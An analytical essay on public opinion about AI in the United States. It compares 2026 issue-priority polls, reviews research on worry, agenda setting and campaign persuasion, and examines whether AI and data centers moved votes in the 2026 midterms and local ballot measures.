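Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues and found that it had risen in importance more than any other in the past year. The firm doesn't explain in its slides how it made the ranking. Few people can put 39 issues in order, so with lists that long pollsters often ask them to compare a few at a time. No respondent could judge all 741 possible pairs, so pollsters can have thousands of respondents each judge a handful. In one version, MaxDiff, people see a small set of issues and pick the most and the least important. If the set has four issues, those two picks show how the person ranks five of the six possible pairs.

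The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a standard model for data from paired choices between issues in 1952. It gives each issue a strength, and the chance that a random person picks one issue over another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the cost of living has a strength of 8, road repairs 1.2 and AI 1, then AI beats road repairs 45% of the time and the cost of living 11% of the time. If AI's strength doubles to 2, it beats road repairs 63% of the time and moves past every issue with a strength between 1 and 2, but it still loses to the cost of living 80% of the time.

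This would explain how AI could rise fastest in Blue Rose's ranking while hardly moving in Echelon's. Echelon asked its question in Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and again in Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), and the share choosing AI first or second was 3% in April and 4% in June and July. Asking people to compare a few issues at a time is the best way to detect movement in the lower half of a list, where a question about the top two issues picks up almost nothing. But ranks give little information about how far apart issues are, and those ranked 20th to 29th may be almost level. A rank in the twenties also doesn't show whether a small group cares intensely about AI or a large group cares a little.

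### The 2026 results side by side

| Pollster, dates and sample | Question | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, July 6–12, 1,793 adults | Which one issue should local candidates for Congress talk about? (in brief; own words) | 2%, including other technology | Economy 27% |
| Napolitan News Service, June 15–18, 2,000 registered voters | What is "the most important political issue right now"? (in brief; own words) | No category of its own | Economy 34%, climate 1% |
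| Echelon, April, likely voters, from Puck | Pick one: "which would you say is the biggest issue facing the country today?" Then the second biggest (list of 16) | 1% first, 3% first or second | Cost of living 27% first, 46% first or second |
| Echelon Insights, June 11–14, 1,012 likely voters | Same | 1% first, 4% first or second | Cost of living 29% and 46% |
| Echelon, July 9–13, 1,004 likely voters, from Puck | Same | 2% first, 4% first or second | Cost of living 29% and 45% |
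| The Argument, May 29–June 3, 3,008 registered voters, from Jain | Top two issues | 6% | 27% think AI is likely to cause human extinction |
| Blue Rose Research, surveys from December 2025 to March 2026 | Ranking of 39 issues | 29th | Largest rise of any issue in a year |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12, 1,119 adults, from EconoTimes | Is this among the most important issues in your vote? (in brief) | 35% | Economy 85%, Iran war 64% |
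| Gallup, October 1–19, registered voters, from EconoTimes | How important is this to your vote for Congress? (in brief; share saying "extremely") | 30%, for data-center construction | Iran war 47% |

Question format changes AI's standing relative to other issues as well as its percentage. When people rated issues separately, about four adults named AI for every ten who named the economy. In Pew's open question, the economy got more than thirteen times as many answers as technology and AI combined. Multiplying by a fixed ratio therefore can't convert results from one kind of question into the other.

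AP-NORC and Gallup asked in October, while the other polls date from July or earlier, so part of the gap could be a real rise in AI's importance over the summer and early fall. Such a rise can hardly explain most of the gap, because the economy shows the same gap between question types. It got 84% in Pew's rating question and 27% in Pew's open-ended question in the same year, and public interest in the economy did not triple between the two.

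Gallup's 30% concerns data centers, which people may oppose because of noise, water use or electricity bills. A voter can call data centers extremely important to her vote without having an opinion on whether AI is dangerous. The figure may also include people who want more data centers built. Still, 30% is high for a category as strict as "extremely important", and it suggests that more voters care about AI when it means a building near their homes.

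Congressional staff seem to have noticed that voters rank AI low. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior staff in April and found that 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be. The figure for AI was 7% among Democratic staff and 5% among Republican staff.

Americans are probably not unusual in giving AI low priority. Battiston and colleagues, whose study also covered Germany and Italy, tried to explain why AI has low salience. Comparing countries would require polls that ask the same question about the same issue, since a German poll that offers a list of issues and an American poll that doesn't would differ even if voters in both countries had the same priorities.

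### Do people who expect extinction give AI priority?

The Argument's poll is the most striking result in the table because its pollsters asked the same people about extinction risk from AI and about their priorities. It found that 27% think AI is likely to cause human extinction and 6% put AI in their top two issues. Since 25% think extinction is likely but don't put AI in their top two, about 2% do both, and about 4% put AI in their top two without thinking extinction is likely.

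| Share of all voters | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction by AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Among voters who think extinction is likely, 2 in 27 give AI priority, or about 7%. Among everyone else it is 4 in 73, or between 5% and 6%. On these figures, voters who believe AI will probably end humanity are hardly more likely than others to put it in their top two. Two-thirds of the voters who gave AI priority did not think extinction was likely. They may have been thinking of jobs, children or data centers, or they may have been enthusiastic about AI.

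The comparison is unreliable because the 2% is a small difference between two large, rounded numbers. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the overlap is between 1% and 3% of all voters. If it is 3%, about 11% of the believers give AI priority, compared with 3% to 5% of the rest. If it is 1%, about 4% of the believers do, compared with 6% to 7% of the rest. Rounding alone therefore makes it impossible to tell whether believers are more likely than other voters to give AI priority, less likely, or equally likely.

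Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The sample contained roughly 810 believers, and a 2% overlap is about 60 people. Even if the rounded figures were exact, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between believers and the rest would run from about zero to 4 percentage points.

Even on the interpretation most favorable to a link between believing AI is likely to end humanity and prioritizing it as an issue, about 89% of voters who hold that belief still put two other issues first. Allowing for chance would lower that only to about 87%.

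The poll can't support the headline on Jain's article, which says that these voters "don't care". A top-two question doesn't distinguish a voter who ranks AI third from one who ranks it last, and AP-NORC's 35% suggests that many people rank AI somewhere in between. Some may also have answered for the present year, as Carol did with groceries, while expecting extinction to be decades away. A pollster could find out by asking the same people how likely they think extinction is, when they expect it, how important AI is to them on its own, and where they rank it among other issues.

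## Why worry seldom becomes priority, and whether messages can change that

Most Americans say they are worried about AI, but only 4% pick it as one of the country's two biggest issues when Echelon shows them a list. They may worry more about other issues, or AI may have little to do with most people's own interests, groups or values. Some campaigners think extinction is too frightening and too strange for people to take in. These explanations call for different messages. Some voters may also see no difference between the parties on AI, or think nothing they do would help, but those reasons have more to do with votes and action than with priority.

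### Whether people run out of worry

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2006) described a "finite pool of worry", the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one risk worries them more, others worry them less. Her main evidence came from an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated their worry about politics, climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10 in two imagined situations. The second situation added a forecast of bad weather. The farmers' worry about climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing in politics had changed.

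If worry about AI worked the same way, a war or a rise in rents would leave people less worried about AI. But the farmers may have rated the four risks relative to each other. A farmer who has just heard that a drought is coming might lower his rating for politics from 7 to 5 to show that the drought is now the bigger problem, even if politics worries him as much as before.

The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a larger test, because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry within weeks. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about the respondent's own family, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale.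 Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

People did talk about climate change much less during the pandemic. Its share of British tweets fell by more than half. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that sharing of climate links on Facebook in the United States fell by 80% as the virus spread in spring 2020. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people's worry about Covid-19 and attention to it increased, their attention to climate change fell but their worry about it did not. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together, only partly because people saw them as related.

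The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* reports mixed evidence on whether other crises displace worry about climate change, and cites research in which that worry fell during the pandemic or during wars. Evensen and colleagues note that youth climate strikes and Australian wildfires came between their two surveys and may have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. They suspect that climate change has become a permanent worry for many people, which may not yet be true of a newer subject like AI. Still, worry about AI doesn't seem easily displaced, because Pew's measure of concern has barely changed since 2023, despite a presidential election and the Iran war.

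A limit on attention therefore fits the evidence better than a limit on worry. It would help explain why so few people name AI when Pew asks for an issue in their own words. But it can't explain Echelon's 4%, because every Echelon respondent saw AI on a list.

### Whether fear of extinction displaces other worries about AI

Critics of extinction warnings often make a version of the finite-pool argument, saying that talk of a future catastrophe distracts people from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024, with participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how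 likely that was and how large the impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The researchers asked the same question in the third and largest experiment and found no drop.

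Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as concern, but ratings of capability, likelihood and impact measure risk belief. Participants could also rate one harm higher without rating another lower. The experiments are good evidence that people who come to take extinction more seriously don't stop believing in the other harms. They don't show whether extinction stories take up newspaper space or legislative time that present harms would otherwise get.

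### The limit that a ranking imposes

Even if people could worry without limit, a ranking would still have a limited number of top places. Suppose Carol's worry is 9 out of 10 for groceries, 8 for her mother's care and 5 for AI. An article raises her worry about AI to 7 and doesn't change the others. She now worries more in total, but AI is still third, so her answer to a question about her top two issues stays the same. If food prices then fall and her worry about groceries drops to 6, AI enters her top two although she worries about it no more than before.

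Researchers can easily mistake this limit for a limit on worry. In *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, Marasco, Romano and Sotis (2023) studied surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 that asked people to name at most two important issues they personally faced. They treated the answers as worries, turned them into shares of a fixed total, and modeled the shares with equations that biologists use for competing species. When concern about the economy grew, concern about the environment often shrank, but when concern about the environment grew, concern about the economy often grew too.

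This is useful evidence that economic problems push other issues down people's lists of priorities, but weak evidence that people run out of worry. Anyone who had already named two issues had to drop one to name another, however worried they were about all three, and when one share of a fixed total grows, the rest must shrink. A message about AI faces the same limit. To make AI a priority, it has to make AI matter more to people than the cost of living or health care, which is much harder than making AI matter more than it did before.

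### What makes an issue personally important

In *Origins of Attitude Importance* (1995), the psychologists David Boninger, Jon Krosnick and Matthew Berent found that an issue matters more to people who think it affects their own interests, who identify with a group or person with a stake in it, or who connect it with their core values. People gave these kinds of reasons when the researchers asked why an issue mattered to them, and each kind predicted personal importance even after the researchers accounted for the others.

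Such evidence can't always show whether people's reasons for caring about an issue started their interest in it or grew out of it. A man who has campaigned against gun control for twenty years will probably say in either case that guns concern his safety, his friends and his freedom.

Self-interest ought to make people rank human extinction highly, since it would kill them all. But Carol puts the chance of an AI disaster in her lifetime at 15%, while her rent is due every month. Group identity doesn't make AI a priority for her either. Gun owners and union members have friends and organizations that keep reminding them of their issue, whereas extinction doesn't threaten any group in particular. Values seem more promising as a source of concern. Someone who believes that no company has the right to gamble with other people's lives may care about AI even if she thinks the chance of disaster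 is small. Good Authority uses abortion to show how these sources can combine. The issue may matter to one person because she or a friend has had an abortion, and to another because of religious belief.

Nearer-term harms seem more likely to become priorities, but they often fall on someone else. In Annenberg's surveys, twice as many people expected AI to hurt employment as worried about their own job or hours. Battiston and colleagues found that political statements about AI and jobs did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, and concluded that people worry about job losses mainly on society's behalf. Unlike an illustrator who has lost clients to image generators, most voters do not have their income and profession at stake.

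Even a harm that does reach someone may raise the priority of an issue other than AI. A father who reads that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill himself may move mental health or children's safety up his list. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about such harms will raise the priority of AI, but respondents in their own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries ranked AI below mental health and unemployment, two problems that AI might make worse.

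People can also respond to a close harm in private. Weber describes a "single action bias", in which people who worry about a risk tend to take one step against it, feel relieved and stop there. For example, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate their fields or buy crop insurance. This evidence is only suggestive, because farmers with storage may have needed the other protections less. Similarly, the father might take away his son's phone and stop worrying, so AI would never become a political issue for him.

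### Death, exponential growth and personal reference points

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings have not mobilized the public. They infer all three from general research. They tested which messages about AI people responded to, but not whether these reasons explain the lack of mobilization.

One reason is that people avoid thinking about their own death, so a message as blunt as "everyone dies" makes them defensive. This explanation draws on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing worldview. The theory has a large experimental literature, but the effect may be less reliable than it looked. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a classic experiment in many laboratories for *Many Labs 4* (2022) and found little or no effect, though defenders of the theory dispute how the team ran and analyzed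 the test.

Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a case that fits the theory badly. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with raising the issue's priority and mobilizing the public. They explain that nuclear war was not abstract to the many viewers who remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be right, but the film is full of death, so it should have failed if reminders of death reliably put people off. People also don't seem to avoid the subject in polls, where most say they are concerned about a threat to human survival, though they could say so and then put it out of their minds.

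People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of task it can do doubles every four months. After three years it could do tasks that take 512 hours. Someone who expected the length to grow by one hour every four months would guess 10 hours. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that scenarios of rapid AI progress therefore feel unrealistic, and they cite research in which even educated people who knew about this bias still showed it. Menon and Zhang's result fits this, since only their most distant date for job losses raised readers' worry.

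But poor intuition for growth can explain only why people think a disaster is unlikely or far off. The quarter of voters who expect extinction but leave AI out of their top two priorities already believe the danger exists, though learning about exponential growth might persuade some of them that it is near.

The third reason is that people have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues base this on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember a word better if they have just decided whether it describes them. But people can remember a message better without giving its subject priority, so the effect is weak evidence for this explanation.

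Weber's work on experience offers better support. In one experiment, people chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, nine cards in ten paid $10 and the rest paid nothing. Among people who saw a chart describing the decks, 72% chose the sure $9, compared with 24% of those who learned by drawing as many cards as they liked. People who learn from experience seldom draw the rare bad card, and they give more weight to recent draws. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years, and never seen it make a worse error than inventing a quotation, is in a similar position. This may be part of why frequent users are less negative about AI.

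In the same experiment, however, people who knew about the bad cards only from a description gave them more weight, and descriptions are all that anyone has of extinction by AI. That would help explain why so many people say they are worried, but it also means a lack of personal experience is harder to blame for the low priority they give AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after famous warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI. This is evidence that a concrete story can draw attention to AI policy. But the searches don't show whether the people searching came to rank AI above other issues, or how long they stayed interested.

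### How news coverage changes the public's list

Coverage can raise an issue's priority, an effect that political scientists call agenda setting. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder collected the classic experiments in *News That Matters* (1987). In one, residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched a recorded television newscast on each of four days, not knowing that the researchers had edited it. Some saw added stories about weaknesses in American defense, while others saw none. A day after the last newscast, those who had seen the added stories ranked defense second among eight national problems, up from sixth before the experiment. In a later experiment, extra stories about inflation had no such effect, probably because viewers already ranked it near the top.

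Iyengar and Kinder also compared stories about individual victims with general reports on the same national problem. The victim stories were no better at making the problem seem important to viewers, and tended to be worse. Campaigns that rely on one family's tragedy run the same risk, because viewers may feel sorry for the family without concluding that the country has a problem.

These participants had agreed to watch, though, and they lived at a time when three networks supplied most national news. People today can scroll past a story about AI. Defense was also a more familiar political issue than AI is now, and presidential candidates argued about it, so a few extra stories may have reminded viewers of something they already considered important.

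Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White ran a field experiment with 48 mostly small American news outlets for *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). Groups of two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on the same broad subject, such as immigration or climate, in whichever of two weeks the researchers chose at random. Over the week of publication, the articles produced about 13,000 extra Twitter posts on each subject. That is about 63% of an ordinary day's posts on that subject, or an increase of about 9% over the week.

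That is a lot for a handful of small outlets, and because the week was chosen at random, it is strong evidence that the articles caused the discussion. But the researchers counted posts and did not ask anyone to rank issues. People may write more about immigration for a week and still think the economy matters most.

### What political statements about AI changed

Battiston and colleagues addressed the question more directly for AI. Their participants read only an invented politician's statement about the technology. Besides the pessimistic warning about jobs and working conditions, the researchers tested two other statements. An optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI. A balanced one described the future as uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before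 continuing, so they probably read it more carefully than they would read a real politician's post.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any of three petitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No significant change |

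All figures are differences from the control group, in which 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less willing to sign. Support for specific measures such as regulation and redistribution rose slightly after every statement, including the optimistic one, so the warning seems to have added little to that support.

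The statements mostly moved people who had started with the opposite view. The warning made job losses a bigger concern mainly among people who had been optimistic about AI, so it was better at persuading optimists than at mobilizing people who were already worried.

Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why politicians seldom talk about AI. They found that AI and automation hardly featured in party leaders' Facebook posts or in the main parties' programs in the three countries. They argue that a politician who raised the subject would find that voters held moderate views and were no more willing to act. This is plausible, and politicians' silence may also keep AI low among voters' priorities. But the researchers did not ask participants how important AI was compared with other issues, so their experiment can't show whether the statements changed its priority.

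### The outcome that few AI experiments measure

Few experiments test whether a message about AI risk raises the issue's rank among other issues. Menon and Zhang measured awareness, worry and policy support. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their article focuses on ratings of AI's effects and gives no results for that question.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people at the Harvard event, which asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% before the event to 96% after it, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. There was no control group, and Nate Soares, one of the paper's two authors, gave the talk. Although the question uses the word "priority", it doesn't rank AI against other issues, since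 people can call all three threats priorities. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement.

Testing whether a message makes AI a priority takes a large sample, because so few people rank it as one to begin with. Suppose 4% of the control group put AI in their top two issues, as in Echelon's polls, and a message raises this to 6%. A researcher would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise to 5% would take about 6,700 per group. Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment had 4,800 people across four groups, or roughly 1,200 in each.

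A researcher could get more out of a smaller sample with MaxDiff, which picks up movement low on the list. She would also have to wait before asking, since people who have just read about AI for five minutes may rank it highly only because it is on their minds. Iyengar and Kinder waited a day. She would need to ask again later too, because the effects on policy views in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had disappeared after two months.

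## When an issue changes votes, and what happened in the 2026 US midterms

If a message did move AI to the top of Carol's list, she might still vote the way she always has. *The American Voter* (1960), by Angus Campbell, Philip Converse, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes, gives three conditions for an issue to affect someone's vote. The voter must have a view on it, care about it at least a little, and think that one party is closer to that view than the other. When the researchers surveyed Americans on a range of policy questions in 1956, at most about a third met all three conditions on any one question.

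Even voters who meet these conditions may not change their vote. Carol also cares about her rent and her mother's care, and she may have voted for the same party since she was 20.

### How much an issue has to weigh

A simple model of voting shows how these things combine. Put AI policy on a scale from 0, no rules for AI companies, to 10, very strict rules. Call the voter's own position x, the Republican candidate's R and the Democrat's D. AI then adds this much to the Democrat's side:

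w × [(x − R)² − (x − D)²]

The weight, w, is how much the voter cares about AI compared with everything else. Each bracketed term is the distance between the voter and a candidate, squared so that a candidate far from the voter loses much more than one slightly off. If the total is negative, AI helps the Republican.

Suppose Carol usually votes Republican, and that habit and all her other concerns give the Republican a lead of 1. She wants strict AI rules, so x is 9. The Republican stands at 4 and the Democrat at 8, so the distances are 5 and 1, their squares are 25 and 1, and the bracket is 24. With a weight of 0.02, AI adds 0.48 to the Democrat's side, which is less than the Republican's lead, so Carol votes Republican. With a weight of 0.05, it adds 1.2, and she votes for the Democrat.

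| Case | w | x | R | D | AI adds | Carol votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 0.48 | Republican |
| She cares more about AI | 0.05 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1.2 | Democratic |
| She wants even stricter rules | 0.02 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.64 | Republican |
| She thinks the Republican wants almost no rules | 0.02 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 1.26 | Democratic |
| The candidates agree | any | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Republican |

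The last row is the hardest for a campaigner, because if both candidates are at 4, no amount of worry or priority can make AI a reason to vote for one over the other. The third row shows why winning more support for regulation may not win votes, since a voter already at 9 can't become much more supportive. The fourth row explains much political advertising. The formula uses the positions Carol believes the candidates hold, so an ad can change her vote by changing what she thinks the Republican's position is, without making her care more about AI.

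An issue with little weight can also decide some votes. A voter with Carol's views but a Republican lead of only 0.3 would switch at the starting weight of 0.02. So AI could affect the votes of more people than the few percent who put it first.

### Where voters think the parties stand

In Pew's July 2026 survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI in general, and NBC News had found much the same in March. A person who agrees with neither party may still be closer to one. If Carol placed the parties at 4 and 6, she would probably say she agreed with neither, yet the bracket would be 16 in the Democrat's favor. But there is no bracket to calculate for someone who can't say which party is closer.

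The positions of members of Congress suggest that this is a fair reading of the parties rather than ignorance. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rates every sitting member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters who feared losing control of AI therefore had little reason to prefer either party, while those who opposed a nearby data center had some.

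Democrats then paid to publicize that difference. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups spent $311 million on ads that mentioned AI data centers, including $234 million on the Democratic side and $71 million on the Republican side. It also reports a post-election survey by the polling firm Hart Research, in which voters in battleground districts gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers. Neither party had an edge in August.

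Climate Power, an advocacy group for clean energy, released the Hart figures to argue that Democrats should regulate data centers, so it had a reason to choose figures that supported its case. The change may also partly result from how people voted. Gabriel Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters often choose a candidate first and then adopt that candidate's positions. Someone who had decided to vote Democratic because of grocery prices might well tell a pollster in November that Democrats were better on data centers too.

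Some Republicans also moved, which narrowed the gap. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, who noticed that Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had become more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who put data centers at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which left Democrats with less of a contrast to campaign on. That explanation would fit the last row of the table. Campaigns may instead have used these ads in the hardest races, where any Democrat would have done worse.

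### What campaign messages do to votes

Even when candidates differ on an issue and a campaign tells voters so, the message may not change votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) pooled 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign visited, phoned or wrote to randomly chosen voters, and researchers later compared their choices with those of voters it had not contacted. The average effect on vote choice in general elections was about zero. Contact long before an election did change people's answers when researchers asked soon afterwards, but the change faded.

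Kalla and Broockman found some exceptions. A campaign could win votes when the opponent held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would object to it. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights campaign found voters who shared its view and told them that the Republican incumbent did not. Campaign contact also worked better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

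Later research has raised the estimate for general elections slightly. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments on ads, mostly from the 2016 presidential race, and reported in *The small effects of political advertising* (2020) that seeing an ad moved vote choice by about 0.7 points on average. People answered soon after watching, so the effect on Election Day was probably smaller. In the 2020 presidential race, Broockman and Kalla found that messages about Joe Biden moved voters more than messages about Donald Trump, whom most people already knew a lot about. That is somewhat encouraging for campaigning on AI, because few voters know what their candidates for Congress think about it.

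Experiments with invented candidates give much larger estimates. Respondents usually read about two made-up politicians whose age, job and policies the researcher has varied at random, then pick one. This is a good way to learn which positions people like, but it has several faults as a forecast of votes. Respondents are told where both candidates stand, which real voters often don't know. The profiles list only a few things, so each gets more attention than it would during a campaign. And a made-up politician has no record, no friends in the district and no attack ads running against the other side. In the formula, the researcher has filled in R and D for the voter, raised w and removed most of the lead of 1.

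In *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020), Trevor Incerti compared field experiments, in which researchers told real voters that a real politician was corrupt, with survey experiments on hypothetical politicians. Corruption information reduced the vote share of hypothetical politicians by about 32 points and that of real politicians by about zero.

The gap is a reason to distrust any poll in which a candidate gains ten points by promising to regulate AI. The comparison is imperfect, because corruption is a different issue from AI and some of the real voters may already have known about the corruption. The AI experiment by Battiston and colleagues has part of the same problem, because it also used an invented politician.

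### What voters told pollsters in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. By November 6 they had 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, which *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) called their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. A few days before the vote, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that AI safety groups insisted AI would move votes, while industry-backed groups accused them of preparing to take credit for other people's wins.

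After the election, each side could cite a poll that supported its view. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in the Newsweek webinar covered by Mills that AI came last, at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes. In contrast, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) collects several of the other results.

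| Poll | Question, in brief | AI or data centers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1%, last on the list | |
| TrueDot.ai, October 29, 1,952 registered voters | What is the most important issue in your vote? | 3% for data centers, 14th of 15 | |
| AP Voter Poll | How much of a factor was this in your vote? | About 25% "crucial" | Corruption and cost of living well above |
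| NBC News exit poll | Same | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" | Crucial or major: corruption 90%, cost of living 89%, Iran war 74% |

The figures differ mostly because the polls asked different kinds of questions, as in the issue rankings before the election. Cygnal and TrueDot asked voters to choose, while NBC asked for separate ratings. NBC's question also combined AI and data centers, so someone angry about her electricity bill and someone afraid of extinction would both have said yes. The CBS and NBC figures are probably not independent. The networks have shared one exit poll in past elections, and both reported that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community.

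TrueDot also tested the effect of question wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much the candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. Because the split was random, the wording must have caused nearly all of the 24-point gap, although OpenAI paid for the survey and the lower number suits an AI company better. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote if the question assumes it did.

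Even a sincere answer of "major factor" doesn't mean the issue changed the vote. A lifelong Democrat who hates the data center near her house may call it a major factor even though she would have voted Democratic anyway. In the formula, the issue adds weight to the side she already favored.

According to Lundry, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data center in their community. CBS News reports that most opponents backed Democrats and concludes that the opposition helped Democratic candidates. But most Republicans also opposed a local data center, and they predominantly voted Republican.

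Imagine 1,000 voters, made up of 400 Democrats, 250 independents and 350 Republicans, with the views on data centers that CBS found. Of these, 760 would oppose a local data center, matching the 76% in the poll. Suppose that data centers have no effect on anyone's vote. Every Democrat votes Democratic, every Republican votes Republican, and independents split evenly whatever their views on data centers. About 59% of the opponents would still vote Democratic. A result showing that most opponents backed Democrats is therefore what one would expect even if the issue had no effect.

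Data centers may still have changed some votes. TrueDot's 3% gives a rough idea of what single-issue voters could have done. If those voters would otherwise have split evenly, and all of them voted Democratic because of data centers, the Democratic margin would have grown by 3 points. That could decide a close race, but it is less than the roughly five points by which Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted in Ohio, where Brown's ads called Husted "the face of data centers". However, the share of such voters may have been higher in Ohio, where many towns were fighting over data center projects, and voters with weak party ties may have switched over an issue that wasn't their top priority.

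### When the data center was the question

On the same day, voters in ten states decided local measures about data centers. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped builders. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a rule requiring a review of large developments. Other tallies differ a little. Reason gives the industry two wins out of 41, and Lundry, who built an election-night tracker, counted one industry win in 47 measures.

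An issue that ranks 14th of 15 can win by landslides when people vote on it directly. Suppose Carol's town asks her whether to ban large data centers. Neither answer has a party's name beside it, so her habit of voting Republican doesn't help her choose. Neither answer would change her rent or her mother's care, though the result might affect her electricity bill. The Republican's lead of 1 in the formula is gone and only the AI term remains, so she votes for whichever answer is closer to her view, whether w is 0.05 or 0.001. Answering also takes her very little effort, because she is already in the voting booth. A ballot question therefore measures which side people are on, but reveals little about how much they care.

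Republicans could vote against data centers and still vote for candidates who favored them, because they did not need to leave their party to stop one from being built. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the Newsweek webinar that Democrats and Republicans voted similarly on data center restrictions in the areas that passed them.

Lundry calculates that the restricting side took 73% of roughly 260,000 votes, and that it did best when the question was concrete. It averaged 81% in advisory votes that asked residents whether they wanted data centers, 79% in votes on particular projects, and 51% in votes on procedural rules that never mentioned data centers, such as a citywide vote on big developments. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of some 546 acres, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

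Opinion in polls also changes with distance. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers nationally, they split 40% to 40%, but 52% opposed data centers in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

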